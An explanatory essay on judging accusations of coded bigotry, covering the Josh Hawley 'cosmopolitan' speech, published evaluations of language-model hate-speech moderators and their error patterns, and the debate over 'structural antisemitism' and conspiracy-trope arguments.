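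A language model given a list of ten suspicious details could easily make the mistake of treating the list's length as evidence. It should first check whether one innocent explanation would account for several of them and, if so, count those details as one piece of evidence.

Guilt by association is a related error. Liking the number 88 links a user to neo-Nazis only as strongly as it links him to NASCAR fans who like the same number. Following an extremist's account or repeating a phrase extremists use is evidence against him only to the extent that innocent people do it less often than extremists do.

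### Josh Hawley's "cosmopolitan elite"

In July 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave the keynote speech at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He argued that a rich and educated class had profited from globalisation at the expense of ordinary Americans. The prepared text, which his office published as *Senator Josh Hawley’s Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (2019), uses the word "cosmopolitan" twelve times. It says that members of this class live in the United States, "but their primary loyalty is to the global community".

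Paul Krugman, a New York Times columnist, advised any Jews who weren't scared by the word "cosmopolitan" to "read some history". The word does have an antisemitic history. Volker Ullrich, a biographer of Hitler quoted in St. Louis Jewish Light's *ADL criticizes Missouri senator for speech*, says that both Nazis and Bolsheviks used it against Jews. A glossary entry on "cosmopolitan elite" by AJC, an American Jewish advocacy group, describes how Stalin's government arrested and tortured Jews as "rootless cosmopolitans". According to the entry, the far right uses the phrase as code today. Its one example is a Facebook post that reads "'Elite cosmopolitan academics?' Just say 'Jews.'", which could have come from an antisemite or from someone mocking one.

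Hawley's critics had several reasons to think he used the word's coded meaning. In the speech, he accused the cosmopolitan class of divided loyalty, an old charge against Jews. He complained of "money changing on Wall Street", a strange phrase for modern finance that recalls the money changers in the Bible. He named four academics as examples of the elite's views, and three of them are Jewish, according to The Times of Israel's *Senator’s speech an anti-Semitic dog whistle or poli-sci speak?*. ThinkProgress, a left-wing news site, added that he could have said "coastal elites" instead.

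Hawley had made much the same argument two months earlier without the word "cosmopolitan". In *Senator Hawley Delivers Maiden Speech in the Senate* (2019), his targets were "aristocrats" who "consider themselves citizens of the world". This helps his critics, because it shows that he had another word and changed it, but it also helps Hawley, because the earlier speech identifies those targets as big banks, technology companies, multinationals and their allies in universities and the media. He also complained about their loyalty in that speech, so the complaint didn't depend on the word "cosmopolitan".

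The change has an ordinary reason. Hawley gave the July speech at a conference about nationalism, and political theorists usually call the opposing view cosmopolitanism. He said he was using the word as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum does, for someone whose "primary allegiance" is to humanity as a whole. That explanation is specific and easy to check against the speech, which criticises Nussbaum by name and quotes another academic, Leo Marx, using nearly the same words about allegiance. Nussbaum and Marx are a likely source for the line about loyalty to the global community, although the May speech had a version of that line and mentioned neither of them.

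Other people use "cosmopolitan" in its ordinary sense. Yoram Hazony, the American-Israeli organiser of the conference, listed academic books with the word in their titles. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Hawley posted a video of a 2018 speech in which Barack Obama described members of an international elite as "modern and cosmopolitan in their outlook". In *‘Cosmopolitan’ is a perfectly fine word for cosmopolitans*, Lowry (2019) also defended Hawley's use of the word. These examples show that the innocent meaning is common, but they don't explain "money changing".

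The academics are weaker evidence than they look. The Week's *GOP Sen. Josh Hawley grossly mischaracterized the views of 4 academics* explains that most of the quotations come from a single 1990s argument about patriotism, in which Marx was replying to Nussbaum. Hawley, or whoever helped him, could therefore have found most of the names in one place without looking for Jews. The article also shows that he treated the academics unfairly. He quoted Lloyd Rudolph, for example, as saying that patriotism "speaks the language of hate and violence", but Rudolph said this only of certain "scoundrel patriots". Misquoting someone isn't evidence of antisemitism, though, and Rudolph is the one academic the Times of Israel doesn't count as Jewish.

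Counting related clues separately can greatly inflate the estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5 percent of speeches attacking American elites are coded attacks on Jews, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that four features are each three times as common in the coded speeches: the word "cosmopolitan", the phrase "citizens of the world", the line about loyalty and the choice of academics. If we treat the features as independent, a speech with all four has odds of 81 to 19, or a probability of 81 percent. But a speaker attacking cosmopolitanism in Nussbaum's sense would probably produce all four. If we count them as one clue, the odds are 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14 percent.

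"Money changing" should raise that figure somewhat, because Nussbaum's essay doesn't explain it. Hawley's record should lower it. In the same week as the speech, he complained on a radio show of "rank anti-Semitism", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Republican Jewish Coalition called him an "amazing advocate for Jews", though it has partisan reasons to defend a Republican senator. Jewish Insider's *More GOP senators sound alarm on right-wing antisemitism* (2025) reports that in November 2025 he called Nick Fuentes's views antisemitic and said conservatives should reject them. Criticising people on his own side is better evidence than criticising opponents, but he did so six years after the speech, so it is only weak evidence of what he meant in 2019.

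Hawley's critics can point to a later episode. On July 4, 2023, he tweeted that the United States was founded "on the Gospel of Jesus Christ" and attributed the words to the founding father Patrick Henry. They actually came from *The Virginian*, a 1956 magazine that blamed Jewish organisations for a conspiracy against white America. The Intercept's *This Week, America Failed to Get Josh Hawley to Feel Shame* (2023) describes how the words later appeared in a 1989 book and in a sermon that a congressman entered into the official record in 2001, before spreading by email. Hawley never corrected the tweet, even after The Intercept asked his office about it.

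Seth Cotlar, the historian who found the quotation's source, warns against using that source as proof that Hawley is an antisemite. In Bunk's *Senator Josh Hawley Tweeted a Christian Nationalist Quote*, he calls that argument "terrible historical thinking", because the quotation had long ago spread to conservatives who didn't share the magazine's views. Anyone who copied it from an email or a website would have seen only Patrick Henry's name. The episode is good evidence that Hawley is careless with quotations, which the 2019 speech had already shown.

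An AI moderator also has to read the speech itself, since some accounts make it sound worse. How to Fight Antisemitism's *Sen. Josh Hawley (R-MO) Delivers Shocking Antisemitic Speech* quotes Hawley as calling the elite "loyal only to the global community". Hawley's phrase in the speech was "primary loyalty", which is closer to Nussbaum's definition and less like an accusation of treason.

Hawley probably meant "cosmopolitan" in its ordinary political sense, though drafts or emails about why "aristocrats" became "cosmopolitans" could change that estimate in either direction. Karen Aroesty, a regional director of the ADL, objected to the speech but told the Kansas City Jewish Chronicle, "I don't think he intended to be anti-Semitic" (*Is it anti-Semitism?*). Still, when she heard "money changing on Wall Street", she heard "Jews". Hawley's staff assured a local Jewish organisation that he had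 not meant anything antisemitic, and the organisation said the staff were "very receptive" to its concerns. In public, Hawley said that the "liberal language police" had lost their minds. Four months later, in *Senator Josh Hawley’s Speech at the 6th Annual American Principles Project Gala* (2019), he criticised the same elite as an "oligarchy", a word that is also on a list of suspected antisemitic codes in the study by Sasse and colleagues.

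## Allowing for the errors models are known to make

The moderator in the earlier calculation wrongly flagged 15 percent of innocent uses, regardless of who wrote them or which group they mentioned. Real models err less evenly. One may flag a news report about an attack on Black women, while another allows an insult to women that it would have flagged if it were aimed at Muslims. Anyone who relies on a model needs to know which way it tends to err to judge how far to trust its verdict. Most of the evidence comes from tests of hate speech in general, and only some of it concerns indirect hostility.

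### Harmless sentences about sensitive subjects

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on three collections of implicit hate speech. Llama 2 and Mixtral flagged far too much. On one collection, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on how the researchers worded the question. GPT-3.5 was more balanced and, if anything, missed too much. These models are now outdated, but newer studies have found the same pattern.

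One of the harmless items was the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". It reports a crime and expresses no hostility, but it names a group and contains words such as "vandals" and "target". The models wrongly flagged harmless sentences less often in a collection where those sentences had either a sensitive group or a sensitive topic, but not both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the combination causes the errors. That is plausible, but they inferred it by comparing whole collections, which also differ in other ways. The obvious danger for an AI moderator is that it will flag posts that discuss coded bigotry without expressing it. An article about people who use "globalist" as code for Jews, for example, has the same combination, because it names a group and describes hatred of it.

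The models' confidence was little help in identifying their mistakes. The researchers measured it by asking the model for a percentage, repeating the question and counting the answers, and reading the probability the model gave each answer. With each method, the scores clustered in a narrow range whether the collection was easy or hard. On the hardest collection, a correct answer from GPT-3.5 had only a 58 percent chance of having a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. For Mixtral the figure was 50 percent, the same as chance. Reading the answer probabilities worked best, at 64 to 67 percent.

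In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) ran eight open models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism and found similar false alarms. The models labelled some posts antisemitic only because they contained a stereotype or an offensive term. They also mislabelled quotations, news-style reports, neutral opinions and a post in which a typing error had turned "likes" into a slur.

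In September 2026, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues) reran an earlier test of hate speech detectors. Perspective API correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so about 15 percent of its flags were right. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". All but one of the other detectors also did badly on texts about gay people.

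However, the original study's results didn't show this problem, and Becker and colleagues trace it to their own cut-off scores. They had set each detector's cut-off where it gave the best overall result, which evidently can still be terrible for one group.

The same researchers used a much newer model, GPT-5-mini, to label texts that people had already labelled. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless, which means it flagged about 92 percent of the hateful texts and 18 percent of the harmless ones. When a model over-flags, a pass is stronger evidence than a flag. A flag from GPT-5-mini would multiply the odds that a text is hateful by about 5, while a pass would divide them by about 10.

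### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur used against them and say it to one another with pride or affection. A reclaimed slur is a kind of dog whistle in reverse, since outsiders hear hostility in what the group means as friendly. Older detectors handled reclaimed slurs poorly. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, cites a test in which a classifier called Detoxify had an F-score of 0.59 out of 1 on outsiders' use of queer slurs and only 0.25 on use within the group.

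Chance and Chang's November 2026 audit covers eight language-model systems, four built for moderation and four for general use. They used 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a dataset unrelated to the similarly named study of extremist forums. A third of the posts contained the n-word, a third a slur for gay people and a third an insult for women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory.

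Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce. Across all three words, the systems scored between -0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the insult for women. On the n-word, nearly every score was negative, and the best was 0.04. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after they received extra definitions. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use.

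Some of this disagreement may come from the design of the audit. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, whereas the models' basic instructions defined the task but gave no surrounding context. WildGuard's designers also built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, not posts like these. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind current ones. Still, platforms run moderation models on isolated posts, so the poor scores are relevant to how companies use them.

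When the researchers added fuller definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models repeated the new vocabulary whichever verdict they gave. "Reclamatory", a word from the added instructions, became the most characteristic word in their explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. F-scores for the verdicts rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems but fell for the other two that could take new instructions. ShieldGemma improved after the researchers told it that reclaimed language doesn't break the policy, but it also gave lower scores to derogatory posts, so it would probably miss more real abuse.

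The models often lacked information about who was speaking, but supplying it carries its own risk. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that adding signs of the speaker's ethnicity changed the hate speech verdicts of four older models, more often for some ethnicities than others. An AI moderator should therefore consider the speaker's group only when it affects what the word means, and should rely on what speakers have said about themselves instead of guessing from their dialect. Even then, membership doesn't settle whether a use is acceptable, because community members disagree about that. If the moderator can't tell whether a slur is reclaimed, a reviewer from that community is more likely to help than a longer definition.

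### Missed hostility

A model that over-flags harmless remarks about one group can still miss hostility towards another. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested this with 421 sentence patterns, filling in each with the names of seven groups in turn. Four recent models from Chinese developers judged the resulting sentences in September 2026. All four looked accurate overall, averaging more than 95 percent across hateful and harmless sentences.

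But two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about the other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

Hy4's reading has some merit, since people who say "women like you" are often angry with one woman. But that doesn't explain why the model treated the other groups differently, or why it missed "Women are just so sickening", which isn't about an individual.

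Wang and Song then gave the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex. The gap shrank slightly for Hy4 and DeepSeek, but the changes could have been due to chance. The definition left out immigrants, and Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about them that it had caught before. Its stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. A platform that lists protected groups in its policy should therefore check which groups the list omits.

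A moderator can look for this kind of error by swapping the group named in a sentence for another and seeing whether its verdict changes without good reason. This only works when the speaker names a group. It doesn't work for "cosmopolitan", which can be used to hint at Jews, because no word hints at women in the same way.

Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on short descriptions of events instead of social media posts. The descriptions covered nearly 9,000 incidents that two Jewish organisations had recorded as antisemitic. GPT-4o missed 6 percent of the incidents in one collection and 2 percent in the other. It flagged none of the thousands of invented reports of harmless events, such as Passover seders, while Llama flagged 1.6 percent.

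These were fairly easy cases. The researchers had excluded from one collection the incidents labelled only as hostile to Israel, and harmless events such as a folk dance class are easy to tell apart from attacks. Even so, adding definitions made some results worse. GPT-4o's misses in the second collection rose from 2 to 9 percent, and Llama's false positives rose from 1.6 to 13.4 percent.

Definitions worked better when the models had to classify the kind of antisemitism described in a report. GPT-4o's F-score for recognising historical symbols and tropes rose from 62 to 75 out of 100. An AI moderator could therefore use a definition to identify the trope an accuser has in mind, without assuming that the definition will also help it judge whether the accusation is true.

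### Differences between models and languages

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, had seven systems score more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups for hate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems agreed most on sentences about groups defined by sexual orientation, and much less on those about groups defined by class, education or interests.

The models' scores also differed for political and religious targets. Mistral's moderation model gave hateful sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.94, while OpenAI's gave the same sentences 0.42. For Christians, the averages ranged from 0.97 to 0.59. These gaps exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in two systems. But Fasching and Lelkes worked out that Mistral's model flags anything above about 0.63 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40. Mistral's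 would therefore flag nearly all the attacks on woke people, while the average score from OpenAI's is close to its cut-off.

The systems also disagreed about praise. For positive sentences about members of the alt-right, Mistral's moderation model gave an average score of 0.96 and GPT-4o gave an average of zero. Mistral's model seemed to treat the group's name as evidence of hate, which would make it unreliable for judging whether a remark by or about the far right contains coded bigotry.

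These systems date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors may agree more. If they don't, one chatbot could confirm an accusation that another would reject. Some of the disagreement is about policy, since many platforms' hate speech rules don't protect political groups. If a company doesn't specify in its rules whether these groups are protected, the outcome will depend on which supplier it chose.

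There is less evidence on languages other than English. Becker and colleagues cite SEA-HateCheck, a test in Southeast Asian languages with little training data, where detectors still fail, especially on slang and implicit hate. Coded bigotry often consists of both, so detectors may judge it poorly in these languages. Fasching and Lelkes cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT did poorly at detecting hate speech in English and worse in other languages.

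Translating the post first won't necessarily help, because a literal translation can remove the coded meaning, as when a French speaker's "Suédois" becomes "Swedes". *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a system for detecting reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, with a separate cut-off for each language because speakers reclaim slurs differently. A moderator that has good test results only in English should treat its verdict on an Italian remark as weak evidence.

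### Better examples and questions

Showing a model well-chosen examples can reduce over-flagging. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, tried this with a small Qwen model and a store of posts that people had already labelled:

1. The system identifies which group the new post is about.
2. It retrieves up to eight labelled posts, starting with those about the same or a similar group.
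3. If those posts are too different in wording and the model seems to be reacting to a word or two, the system replaces them with the most similarly worded posts in the store.
4. The model sees the labelled posts and then judges the new one.

Recall was 17.6 points higher than precision without examples and 9.4 points higher with the full method. Precision rose from 58 to 68 percent and recall from 76 to 78 percent, so the gap did not narrow merely because the model flagged less. Eight random examples barely narrowed the gap. Choosing the eight most similarly worded posts reduced it to 10 points, and the full method's extra steps mainly improved accuracy.

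A moderator judging "inner city" could use the simpler version and retrieve labelled uses of the phrase, both coded and innocent. But even with examples, the Qwen model still passed "I have even less sympathy for refugees now" as a personal opinion.

More specific questions also help. Patel and colleagues wrote instructions that led each model through five steps, which included checking whether the writer was being sarcastic, quoting someone or reporting news, and whether the post promoted antisemitism or warned against it. Combined with taking the majority answer from several runs, these instructions raised F-scores by 0.03 to 0.13 compared with telling the model to think step by step. The best model still made many errors, scoring 0.66 out of 1.

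The researchers then removed one step at a time. The questions about sarcasm and criticism, about promotion or warning, and about the writer's attitude to Jews contributed most. Removing the instruction to check the post against a formal definition of antisemitism may have improved the results for most models. This result and the mixed effects of definitions in the other studies suggest that a platform should put less effort into refining its definition of hate and more into having the model identify what the speaker is doing with the words.

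### Background knowledge and community agents

Some coded remarks make sense only to a reader who knows the history behind them. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) tried to supply that knowledge in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*. In their system, one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judges a post. If its judgment is uncertain, it gets input from a second copy, a "community agent" given Wikipedia articles about the group in question. For a remark about returning to how things used to be in the South, the articles would cover slavery and segregation. The first copy then makes the final decision.

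The researchers tested it on 600 short sentences about six groups and compared it with the same model on its own. The table also shows how much each verdict should change the odds, calculated from the two error rates.

| Method | Hateful sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged | A flag multiplies the odds by | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 42% | 2.3% | 18 | 0.6 |
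| Step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 4.5% | 13 | 0.4 |
| Community agents | 75% | 3.1% | 24 | 0.3 |

Unlike GPT-5-mini on HateBench, Gemini flagged too few sentences here. Its flags were strong evidence of hate, but it missed more than half of the hateful sentences when asked the plain question, so a pass told moderators little. Community agents made both flags and passes more informative. The numbers in the last two columns are rough because they are based on only a few mistaken flags.

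This is the largest improvement among these remedies, but the test conditions were favourable. The system received the name of the target group with each sentence, and working out the target is often the hardest part of judging a coded remark. Hateful sentences were also common. If only 1 percent of posts were hateful, about one in five flags from a system with these error rates would be correct. Extra background can also cause errors, as when Brook and Markov's classifier flagged a warning about groypers after receiving background that described groypers as hateful.

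Some of the remaining errors are debatable. For example, the system allowed a remark that told women they "already have the right to vote" and asked why they were fighting for it. Gajewska and colleagues count this as a mistake. The remark is dismissive, but a platform might reasonably treat it as an argument about feminism and leave it up.

A community agent is still a language model supplied with Wikipedia articles, and giving a model an identity can make it partisan. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that two large models detected more hate against the left when told to adopt a left-wing persona, and more hate against the right when told to adopt a right-wing one. An agent representing the accuser's community might similarly over-flag speech as hateful to that community. A moderator could ask the agent about a phrase's meaning and history, and leave the verdict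 to a model without a persona.

### Referral to a person

Many platforms would like the model to decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to human reviewers. This works only if the model can identify the doubtful cases. In Wang and Song's test, a correct answer from GLM-5.3-Flash had a 93 percent chance of carrying higher confidence than a wrong one, which is much better than the models of 2024. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash the chance was 78 percent, and 84 percent of its wrong answers had a confidence of at least 0.9. If a platform referred only the cases below 0.9, reviewers would see at most 16 percent of MiniMax's mistakes. The models also weren't noticeably less confident when they were wrong about women, so referring low-confidence cases wouldn't close that gap.

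A platform can also refer cases on which two models disagree. MiniMax missed only two of the hateful sentences about women, so comparing its answers with Hy4's would have exposed most of Hy4's misses. But models often make the same mistakes. All four models were wrong on 26 items, and if their errors had been independent, that number would have been about three. Most of the 26 were insults to individuals, such as "You are human garbage", which the test doesn't count as hate speech because they attack no protected group. Agreement among four models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent judges.

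It is safer to choose some cases for review by type, however confident the model is. Good candidates include reclaimed slurs, quoted hate speech, and posts in languages in which nobody has tested the model. MiniMax, for example, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it.

None of these studies measured how many errors remained after a person reviewed the referred cases. The reviewer's knowledge probably matters a great deal, since the crowdworkers in the test by Kruk and colleagues recognised dog whistles less often than GPT-4 did. A platform that refers a remark about "Suédois" should send it to someone who knows the French subculture that uses the word as code.

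## Testing a claim that a statement has the structure of a bigoted trope

A reviewer who knows French online slang can settle what "Suédois" means, but some accusations of bigotry don't depend on a coded word. For example, someone posts that a few billionaires secretly run the government, and a reader replies that antisemites say the same of Jews. The post may not mention anyone Jewish. The reader is using an argument from shared structure, which holds that a statement is bigoted because it has the same form as a bigoted trope.

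### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reader's argument looks like this:

1. An old antisemitic story says that Jews secretly use their money to control governments.
2. This post says that a few billionaires secretly use their money to control the government.
3. So the post has the same form as the antisemitic story.
4. So the post is antisemitic.

The first three steps may all be true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. In the 1920s the world's leading light-bulb makers secretly agreed to sell bulbs that burned out sooner. Anyone who exposed them was correctly accusing a small international group of secretly manipulating the economy. Many true claims about cartels and lobbying have this structure.

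The accuser therefore needs another premise. It might be that the speaker privately has Jews in mind, that readers will think of Jews whatever the speaker meant, or that people so rarely say such things about anyone else that the form alone is good evidence. Any of these could be true of a particular post, but resemblance to the trope doesn't establish them.

### Stories that change their villain

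The accuser has some historical support, because people have told much the same conspiracy story about different groups. In *Money rules the world, but who rules the money?*, Rathje traces the story of a Jewish world conspiracy back to the Middle Ages, when Christians described Jews as allies of the Antichrist. They made similar charges against Tatars, witches and lepers. Opponents of the French Revolution blamed it on philosophers and Freemasons, and at first gave Jews only a minor part in the plot. By the early 20th century, Jews had become the alleged masterminds in *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that claims to record their plan to rule the world.

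After the Holocaust, open antisemitism became unacceptable in West German public life. In 1986 the researchers Werner Bergmann and Rainer Erb argued that people had begun to express it indirectly, by leaving out the word "Jewish", keeping the stereotype, and trusting informed readers to understand who was meant.

The campaign against the financier George Soros shows how an old story can be retold about a new person. *On the Logic of Conspiracy Theories and the Soros Myth* (Pisanty, 2024) recounts the campaign, drawing on a BuzzFeed News investigation. Two American political consultants, Arthur Finkelstein and George Birnbaum, had helped the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán defeat his main rivals and needed an enemy for the next campaign. They chose Soros, who is Jewish and was born in Hungary. Many people already disliked him for betting against the British pound in 1992 or for funding liberal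 groups across Eastern Europe. Internet memes showed him as an octopus or a puppet master, as earlier propagandists had shown Jews.

Finkelstein and Birnbaum were Jewish, and Pisanty doubts that reviving antisemitism was the main aim of anyone involved. The campaign also used the reasonable objection that a private citizen shouldn't be rich enough to run his own foreign policy. So a person who repeats the Soros story may have absorbed the trope, the objection or both.

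Rathje checked how often Facebook posts have the structure of an antisemitic trope, and how often those posts are antisemitic. He took the 20 most popular posts from the first half of 2017 on each of ten German-language pages that spread conspiracy theories, 200 posts in all. He looked for 14 accusations that the *Protocols* make against Jews, such as controlling the press, and counted them no matter who was accused. They appeared in 78 posts. Of those, 72 had no direct antisemitic content, six contained coded antisemitism and none was openly antisemitic.

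The coded posts include examples of this detour. One discussed the end of the 500-euro note, asked who rules the money, and quoted a line attributed to Mayer Amschel Rothschild, the founder of the Jewish banking family. Sometimes the villain became clear only over several posts. On the page of Christoph Hörstel, who leads a fringe party, one post complained of "cartel media" and another of a worldwide cartel of banks. A third described Emmanuel Macron as a financier from the "Rothschild-area" whom the media supported on their masters' orders. An AI moderator that received only the first of these posts would have no sign that a later one would invoke the Rothschild name.

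But even on pages devoted to conspiracy theories, only about 8 percent of the posts with the trope's structure contained antisemitism that Rathje could identify. Rathje still concludes that antisemitism and conspiracy ideology are hard, perhaps impossible, to tell apart. The figure is low partly because the matching was very loose. For example, "Don't let yourselves be manipulated by the hypocritical politicians!!!" counted as an accusation that conspirators control puppet governments. One of the examples of coded antisemitism is also doubtful, since the post only praised a German politician for, among other things, criticising how Israel distributes water.

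There is less evidence that readers complete the pattern. When a magazine's page called Soros the "puppet master" behind several revolutions, one reader commented that Rockefeller and Rothschild also had to be "disposed of", and another agreed. They linked Soros to the Rothschilds, who are Jewish, but also to the Rockefellers, who are Baptists. Rathje didn't study the comments systematically.

### The dispute over structural antisemitism

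Some writers, mostly in Germany, say that a way of thinking can be "structurally antisemitic" even if it doesn't involve Jews. The idea owes much to the Marxist historian Moishe Postone. His essay *Anti-Semitism and National Socialism* (1986, first published in 1980) argues that racists usually imagine other groups as physically or sexually threatening, whereas antisemites imagine Jews as a hidden power behind everything. For example, a Nazi poster showed a Jew holding the strings of two puppets, a British plutocrat and a Soviet commissar, who threatened an honest German worker from either side.

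Postone's explanation starts from how capitalism looks to the people who live under it:

1. Impersonal economic forces disrupt people's lives, and nobody in particular is in charge of them.
2. Factories and their products seem solid and natural, while money and finance seem abstract and alien.
3. People therefore blame finance alone for what the whole system does, and regard industry as healthy.
4. Antisemites then give finance a face by identifying it with Jews.

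This account explains why antisemites think as they do. Some later writers have reversed it, treating people who blame finance as antisemites. Weekly Worker's *Abstraction and obfuscation*, a review of a book against Postone, quotes a panellist on German radio who said that criticism of banks always comes down to "the wicked Jew". Ullrich (2022), in *Mit und ohne Juden*, reports that activists have described the Occupy movement as an antisemitic pogrom, and a peaceful protest about inequality in a wealthy part of Berlin as an antisemitic campaign of expropriation. The inference is mistaken because, even if every antisemite hated bankers, most people who hate bankers could have nothing against Jews.

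The sociologist Thomas Haury helped to give structural antisemitism its name. Ullrich recounts that Haury cautiously wrote in 2002 that one could call certain left-wing ways of thinking antisemitic in structure, though not in content. In 2021 Haury and Klaus Holz called the label misleading because Jews aren't the enemy in such thinking and the same patterns are important in many other worldviews. Urban, in *Antisemitismuskritik*, keeps the term but uses it only for ideas that antisemites could easily adopt, and doesn't consider holding such an idea grounds for an accusation of antisemitism.

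A moderator needs to know how many beliefs with the structure of an antisemitic trope are antisemitic. Ellmers (2026) may well be right that hatred of Jews has had a lasting structure across historical periods, including a habit of explaining events by conspiracy, and that this structure sets it apart from racism. But that argument concerns what antisemitic beliefs have in common.

Ullrich thinks the two sides often talk past each other because one believes antisemitism has to involve hostility to Jews as Jews, while the other believes a statement's form can be enough. Ullrich prefers the narrower concept but says no neutral authority can decide between the two concepts. An AI moderator also has a practical reason to choose the narrower one, because most people who read "this is antisemitic" will take it to mean hostility to Jews.

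Ullrich also asks why some people who agree with him want a strict definition of antisemitism but accept loose definitions of racism and sexism. A moderator that requires evidence of hostility to Jews before it condemns a remark about bankers should also require evidence of hostility to Black people before it condemns a remark about crime.

### What a statement says and what the speaker does with it

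On July 22, 2020, John Kass, the lead columnist of the Chicago Tribune, wrote that Soros was "flying under the radar" and remaking the justice system in American cities by spending millions to help elect prosecutors. The board of the reporters' union called the column an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and the newspaper moved Kass off the prominent page where his column had run for years.

*How to Spot an Anti-Semitic Trope, and What to Do About It* (Rossi, 2020), an essay for the Prindle Institute, uses the case to separate a statement's content from its use. The content is what the words literally say, and the use is what the speaker means to convey. The essay also distinguishes a conspiracy by people who happen to be Jewish from a Jewish conspiracy, which would act on behalf of Jews as a group. A statement repeats this kind of trope only if its content describes Jewish people trying to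 control an institution and the speaker means that they are doing it as Jews.

On Rossi's account, two people can say the same sentence and only one of them be at fault. He rejects strict liability, under which people are responsible for an outcome even if they neither meant it nor could have foreseen it. He thinks it would restrict political debate too much, for example by putting criticism of Jewish donors to progressive causes off limits. He considers speakers blameless if they neither intended to suggest a Jewish conspiracy nor could reasonably have foreseen that their words were antisemitic, or if they made a good-faith effort to prevent that reading.

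Rossi is more critical of Kass. He argues that Kass was at best negligent, because he must have known that open antisemites spread theories about Soros, and because he gave Soros undeserved emphasis when multimillion-dollar contributions are common. It is fair to expect a newspaper columnist to know about those theories, but less fair to expect it of an ordinary user who has never come across them. The argument about emphasis is weaker. Kass was writing about prosecutors, so Soros should be compared with other people who spent millions on electing prosecutors, and Rossi doesn't name any.

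In *Elon Musk and the inevitability of antisemitism*, Kerstein comes close to the strict liability that Rossi rejects. Musk compared Soros to Magneto, a comic-book villain who survived the Holocaust, and added that Soros "hates humanity". Kerstein considers Soros a legitimate target of criticism and criticises him sharply himself. But he calls most criticism of Soros "objectively antisemitic", whatever the critic's motive, because antisemites will use even accurate attacks.

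Kerstein is probably right about what antisemites will do. But by his standard, a true sentence becomes antisemitic because of who repeats it, and a critic can avoid that only by keeping quiet. Kerstein doesn't want censorship and asks only that critics try to limit the damage. That is sensible advice to a writer, but an AI moderator that adopted his definition would have to label accurate reporting on Soros's donations as antisemitic.

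### What the two definitions of antisemitism add

Platforms that want an agreed standard usually use one of two texts. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted the first in 2016. The text defines antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews" (IHRA, 2024), and then lists examples. Two of them, reproduced in Redditch Borough Council's *International definition of antisemitism*, are the myth of a world Jewish conspiracy and the accusation that Jewish citizens are more loyal to Israel than to their own countries.

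A group of scholars wrote the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (2021) as an alternative to the IHRA definition, which they found unclear. Its guideline on coded speech gives "The Rothschilds control the world" as a coded statement about Jews and finance, and adds that "grossly exaggerating" Israel's influence can be coded too. The declaration says that recognising coded speech is, in many cases, "a matter of context and judgement".

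The IHRA text also relies on context, saying only that its examples "could" be antisemitic, "taking into account the overall context". But its conspiracy example concerns claims about Jews, so a moderator can't apply it to a post about bankers without first deciding that "bankers" means Jews. The definition doesn't explain how to decide that. The Jerusalem Declaration does identify this problem, though its example is easy because it names a Jewish family and accuses it of controlling the world.

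People often treat IHRA's examples as clear signs of antisemitism, which Ullrich points out contradicts the text. New Jewish Narrative's *IHRA Definition of Antisemitism*, which is critical of the definition, attributes this to the difference between a research tool and a legal one. A researcher can read the "could" that introduces the examples as a reason to investigate further, but an official, or a model that has to answer "safe" or "unsafe", may ignore the word. Supporters reply that the lack of a definition also did harm. NGO Monitor's *The Jerusalem Declaration’s Bogus Definition of Anti-Semitism* says it led to ineffective policies and wilful blindness. Neither text replaces examining the particular statement.

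### Four tests

An AI moderator can examine the statement by asking four questions.

1. Does the claim depend on the target's membership of a group?
2. How many innocent claims have the same features?
3. Is there evidence for the claim?
4. Would the speaker say the same of a comparable target?

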